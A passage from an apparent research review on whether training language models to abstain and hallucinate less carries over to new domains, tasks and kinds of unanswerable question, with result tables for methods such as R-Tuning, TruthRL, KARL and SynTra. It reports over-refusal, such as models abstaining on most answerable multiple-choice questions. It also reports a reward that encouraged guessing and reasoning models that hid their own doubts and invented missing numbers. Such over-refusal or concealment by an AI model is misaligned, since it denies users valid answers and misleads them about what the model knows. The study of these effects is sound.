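Gu and colleagues also tested their model on biographies, which were not in its training data. Its FActScore rose from 30.3 to 39.4, close to the 40.5 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times as large. But the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while the larger model gave 23.6. Wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2. Dropping facts at random would not have changed the score, so the model dropped a larger share of its false facts than of its correct ones. Shorter biographies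 also tend to keep to the best-known facts, so brevity could explain part of the gain. Tian's method, applied to the same Llama model, scored 38.0 with 15.9 correct facts. The masked loss therefore scored 1.4 points higher than Tian's method but gave about a quarter fewer correct facts.

Newman and colleagues ran a fuller test in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They trained models on the models' own filtered text in one domain, then tested them in the other two. The table shows the results with the internal filter, a probe that keeps claims the model seems to represent as true.

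| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral-7B: supported | Claims | Refused | Llama-2-7B: supported | Claims | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biographies | nothing | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0% |
| biographies | plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% | 55.2% | 10.9 | 44.6% |
| biographies | medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% | 49.2% | 9.5 | 32.4% |
| plots | nothing | 13.6% | 10.0 | 0% | 47.4% | 21.1 | 0% |
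| plots | biographies | 59.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% | 53.2% | 12.8 | 0.5% |
| plots | medical terms | 54.1% | 10.3 | 0.7% | 46.4% | 9.1 | 14.7% |
| medical terms | nothing | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0% | 33.2% | 68.3 | 0% |
| medical terms | biographies | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0% | 49.2% | 28.2 | 0% |
| medical terms | plots | 52.0% | 18.8 | 0.7% | 45.2% | 22.9 | 0.4% |

The share of supported claims rose in 11 of the 12 cases, though it never matched training on the tested domain itself.

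Most of these gains came with much shorter answers, and some came with many refusals. Mistral refused 44.5% of requests for biographies after training on plots, compared with 29.3% after training on biographies. Its score of 68.6% is therefore less impressive than it looks, particularly if it mostly refused requests about obscure people. Llama-2 became slightly less accurate at describing plots after training on medical terms. It also made fewer than half as many claims and refused 14.7% of requests. Part of the reason may be that the medical training set had only 500 terms, while the other sets had 7,207 people and 2,257 plots.

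In one case, neither shorter answers nor refusals can explain the gain. After training on biographies, Mistral's accuracy on plots rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, while it still made ten claims per plot and refused only 2.5% of requests. But its starting accuracy was suspiciously low, which weakens the evidence for a general gain in accuracy. Untrained Llama-2 scored 47.4% on the same plots and gained only 5.8 points from the same kind of training. Mistral's accuracy also rose, to 52.1%, when it was trained on randomly chosen claims about other plots, although it then refused two thirds of requests. Mistral may have had some problem with plot summaries that almost any fine-tuning of this kind would fix. The cross-domain tests did not include a control trained on random claims, and they did not check whether the claims had become vaguer.

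The internal filter kept its small advantage over the external filter, which checks claims against Wikipedia, in 11 of the 12 cross-domain comparisons.

For short answers, the best comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained every method on Natural Questions and then tested it on other datasets. TriviaQA has easier general-knowledge questions, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. Besides the methods already described, the table includes RLKF, which uses DPO with preferences among right answers, abstentions and errors. Each cell gives the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got right, abstained on and got wrong.

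| Training | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| RLKF | 57.6 / 23.2 / 19.2 | 43.3 / 27.6 / 29.1 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 |
| GRPO, +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL's reward | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
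| KARL | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

On BioASQ, TruthRL's reward almost eliminated wrong answers but reduced right ones from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL cut wrong answers to 9.5% and slightly raised right ones. TruthRL's reward was a better choice than KARL on Natural Questions if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than 1.5 times the credit for a right one, but on BioASQ the penalty would have to be 3.4 times the credit. KARL's BioASQ results were weaker with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 21.8% and right ones stayed at 43%.

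### A new answer format

R-Tuning failed badly on multiple choice. The original Llama got 81.7% of the ARC questions right, while the R-Tuned model got 10.3% right and abstained on 87.8%. If a model refused at random, the answers it still gave would be right about as often as before. To check whether the models instead refused questions they were more likely to get wrong, the table shows the share of each Llama model's answers that were right, excluding refusals.

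| Training | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| R-Tuning | 86% | 81% | 84% |
| RLKF | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| GRPO, +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 77% | 66% | 82% |
| TruthRL's reward | 91% | 91% | 88% |
| KARL | 89% | 86% | 88% |

R-Tuning's refusals were selective on trivia and biomedicine but close to random on ARC, so mostly a tendency to refuse carried over to multiple choice. Llama's refusals on ARC may have been slightly selective, since ordinary SFT lowered its accuracy there to 77.6%, but a model that recognised its limits would have answered far more questions. R-Tuning did less damage to Qwen, which abstained on 45.0% of the ARC questions and answered 96% of the rest correctly.

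TruthRL's reward and KARL both kept some selectivity in every setting. Plain GRPO is the fairer baseline for them because it improves answers without any abstention. Both beat it by about 6 points on ARC and by 20 or more on BioASQ, the clearest sign in these comparisons that a model can apply some knowledge of its limits to unfamiliar questions. With RLKF, neither accuracy nor caution carried over, and Llama's wrong answers on ARC more than doubled.

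Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that gains carry over to questions unlike the training data. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, which asks about facts that change over time and supplies a long document with each question. Some questions have no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The researchers then tested the models on SQuAD, which also asks about passages, and on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag.

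After SFT on the easier TimeQA questions, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 69% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, up from 13%, but it also refused 330 answerable ones, up from 19. It improved much less on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, it correctly abstained on 42 of about 240 unanswerable questions, up from 17, and refused 92 answerable ones. On HellaSwag, it correctly abstained on 33 of 240 and refused 134 answerable ones.

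Reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions made a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at abstaining within TimeQA than SFT did. On SQuAD, however, the same model abstained on only 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, so it had probably learned cues specific to TimeQA. The reward also encouraged guessing. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an exactly right answer earned 2, and a wrong answer earned 0. Suppose a question has a 60% chance of being answerable, and the model would find the answer half the time if there is one. Abstaining would then earn 0.4 points on average and answering at least 0.6, even though the answer would be wrong 70% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable training questions from 12.4% to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

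*Abstain-R1* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained to abstain with reinforcement learning, also abstained outside the domains it was trained on. But one of the tests used niche questions about Carnatic music, which few models know much about, so a general tendency to refuse could produce the same result.

### A new task

Training on factual questions can also affect how a model handles reasoning. Gao and colleagues tested their Llama models on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. TruthRL's reward lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4% and raised the abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1%. With KARL, accuracy was 62.5% and the abstention rate was 11.3%. On school mathematics, neither method lowered accuracy, and neither model abstained on more than 3% of problems.

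Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, tested a much larger change of task. They wanted to reduce faithfulness hallucinations in summaries, which are slow and expensive to check. Their method, SynTra, trains a model on an artificial task where hallucinations are trivial to detect. For example, the model receives a list of random names and has to give the first five whose first name starts with E, in order. Any name that is not on the list is a hallucination. A program can generate any number of these examples, and the researchers used it to make 100,000.

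The experiments used Orca and Vicuna, two 13-billion-parameter chat models built on Meta's first Llama. Before training, each model gave exactly the right list less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names on the list.

Jones and colleagues compared fine-tuning all of the models' weights with tuning only the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the researchers added a sequence of adjustable numbers to the end of the message, in the form the model uses to represent words. They expected the tuned message to work like a high-level instruction and so carry over to other tasks.

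A model that trains only on lists of names may pick up habits that do not suit other tasks. Correct answers in the names task never contain a line break, for example, so a model may learn to avoid line breaks and stop a report after "The items are:". Jones and colleagues therefore added reference data, 50,000 prompts based on passages from SQuAD, and penalised the model for departing from its original output on them:

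loss = 0.5 × L(names) + 0.5 × L(reference)

L(names) is the penalty for failing to predict the correct list, and L(reference) is the KL divergence from the original model. Kaplan's self-distillation uses the same idea, and it also limited forgetting when the training data was Alpaca's general instructions.

The researchers then tested the models on three real tasks: answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 judged whether each output contained anything the source did not support. The table gives the average hallucination rate over the three tasks.

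| What they trained | Training data | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| all weights | names | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| all weights | names and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| system message | names | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| system message | names and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Tuning all the weights taught both models the names task, but it made Orca hallucinate more on real tasks, with or without the reference data. Tuning the system message with the reference data helped both models. More than four fifths of Orca's gain came from clinical reports, where its hallucination rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6% on a test of 207 conversations. Its rate fell by only about 2 percentage points on each of the other two tasks. Vicuna gained less overall, and its rate on meeting summaries rose from 31.4% to 33.3%. Jones and colleagues chose the training settings using only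 Orca, which may have put Vicuna at a disadvantage.

After training, Orca's clinical reports mentioned fewer drugs, symptoms and other entities that did not appear in the conversation, down from 9.9 to 8.0 per report. They mentioned nearly as many that did appear, 16.9 compared with 17.2 before training, so the improvement did not come from writing less. The count of unsupported entities is misleading on its own. The Vicuna model whose weights were trained only on names had the lowest count, 1.4 per report, but it also mentioned only 0.2 entities from the conversation.

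SynTra is the best evidence here that a gain can carry over to a completely different task, but it concerns a different skill from abstention. The names task requires no knowledge of the world, since every correct answer is in the prompt. Orca seems to have learned to keep to the text it is given, which would not help it abstain when it can't recall a singer's television appearances.

### A new reason to abstain

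Most abstention training covers questions whose answers the model happens not to know. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They cover six situations:

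- the answer is unknown to anyone,
- the question rests on a false premise,
- the answer has changed since the model's training,
- the answer depends on personal opinion,
- the context lacks a necessary detail,
- the user's intention is unclear.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, without training any of them to abstain. The models did well on questions with no known answer and unevenly on the rest. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, so greater size did not help.

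The study also followed Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. SFT and DPO made the models abstain correctly more often in most situations, but SFT sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained few such questions. If so, learning to abstain in some situations did not carry over to one that was rare in the training data. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks, reduced abstention.

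Training for reasoning had a similar effect. In two reasoning models, correct abstention was on average 24% lower than in the ordinary chat models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. The researchers made problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to report it.

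If models already have this signal, fine-tuning may only need to teach them to use it when they answer. But the signal may differ between subjects. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers based on selected neurons detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains, not far above chance. That fits the weak transfer of many probes, and it suggests that training on one subject may teach a model to use only part of the signal.

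Newer models still differ widely. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with 300 questions about features of the video game *Minecraft* that players' documentation described only after March 2025. One asks how much protection copper horse armour gives (4 points). A model whose knowledge predates the item should say it doesn't know, but Qwen3-32B asserted that the item does not exist and gives no protection. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

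Access to documents mattered more. Without documents, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 6.0% of the unanswerable questions. When a search tool supplied five passages from the older documentation, which did not contain the answers, the model abstained on 83.3%. The passages typically listed related items, such as leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the model could probably detect that copper horse armour was missing. Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern, though usually weaker, in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

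Small changes in wording also had an effect. Each question followed a short scene from the game, such as a player riding across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scene, average correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved. A model's abstention rate on bare questions may therefore overstate how often it will admit ignorance when users add familiar detail to the same questions.
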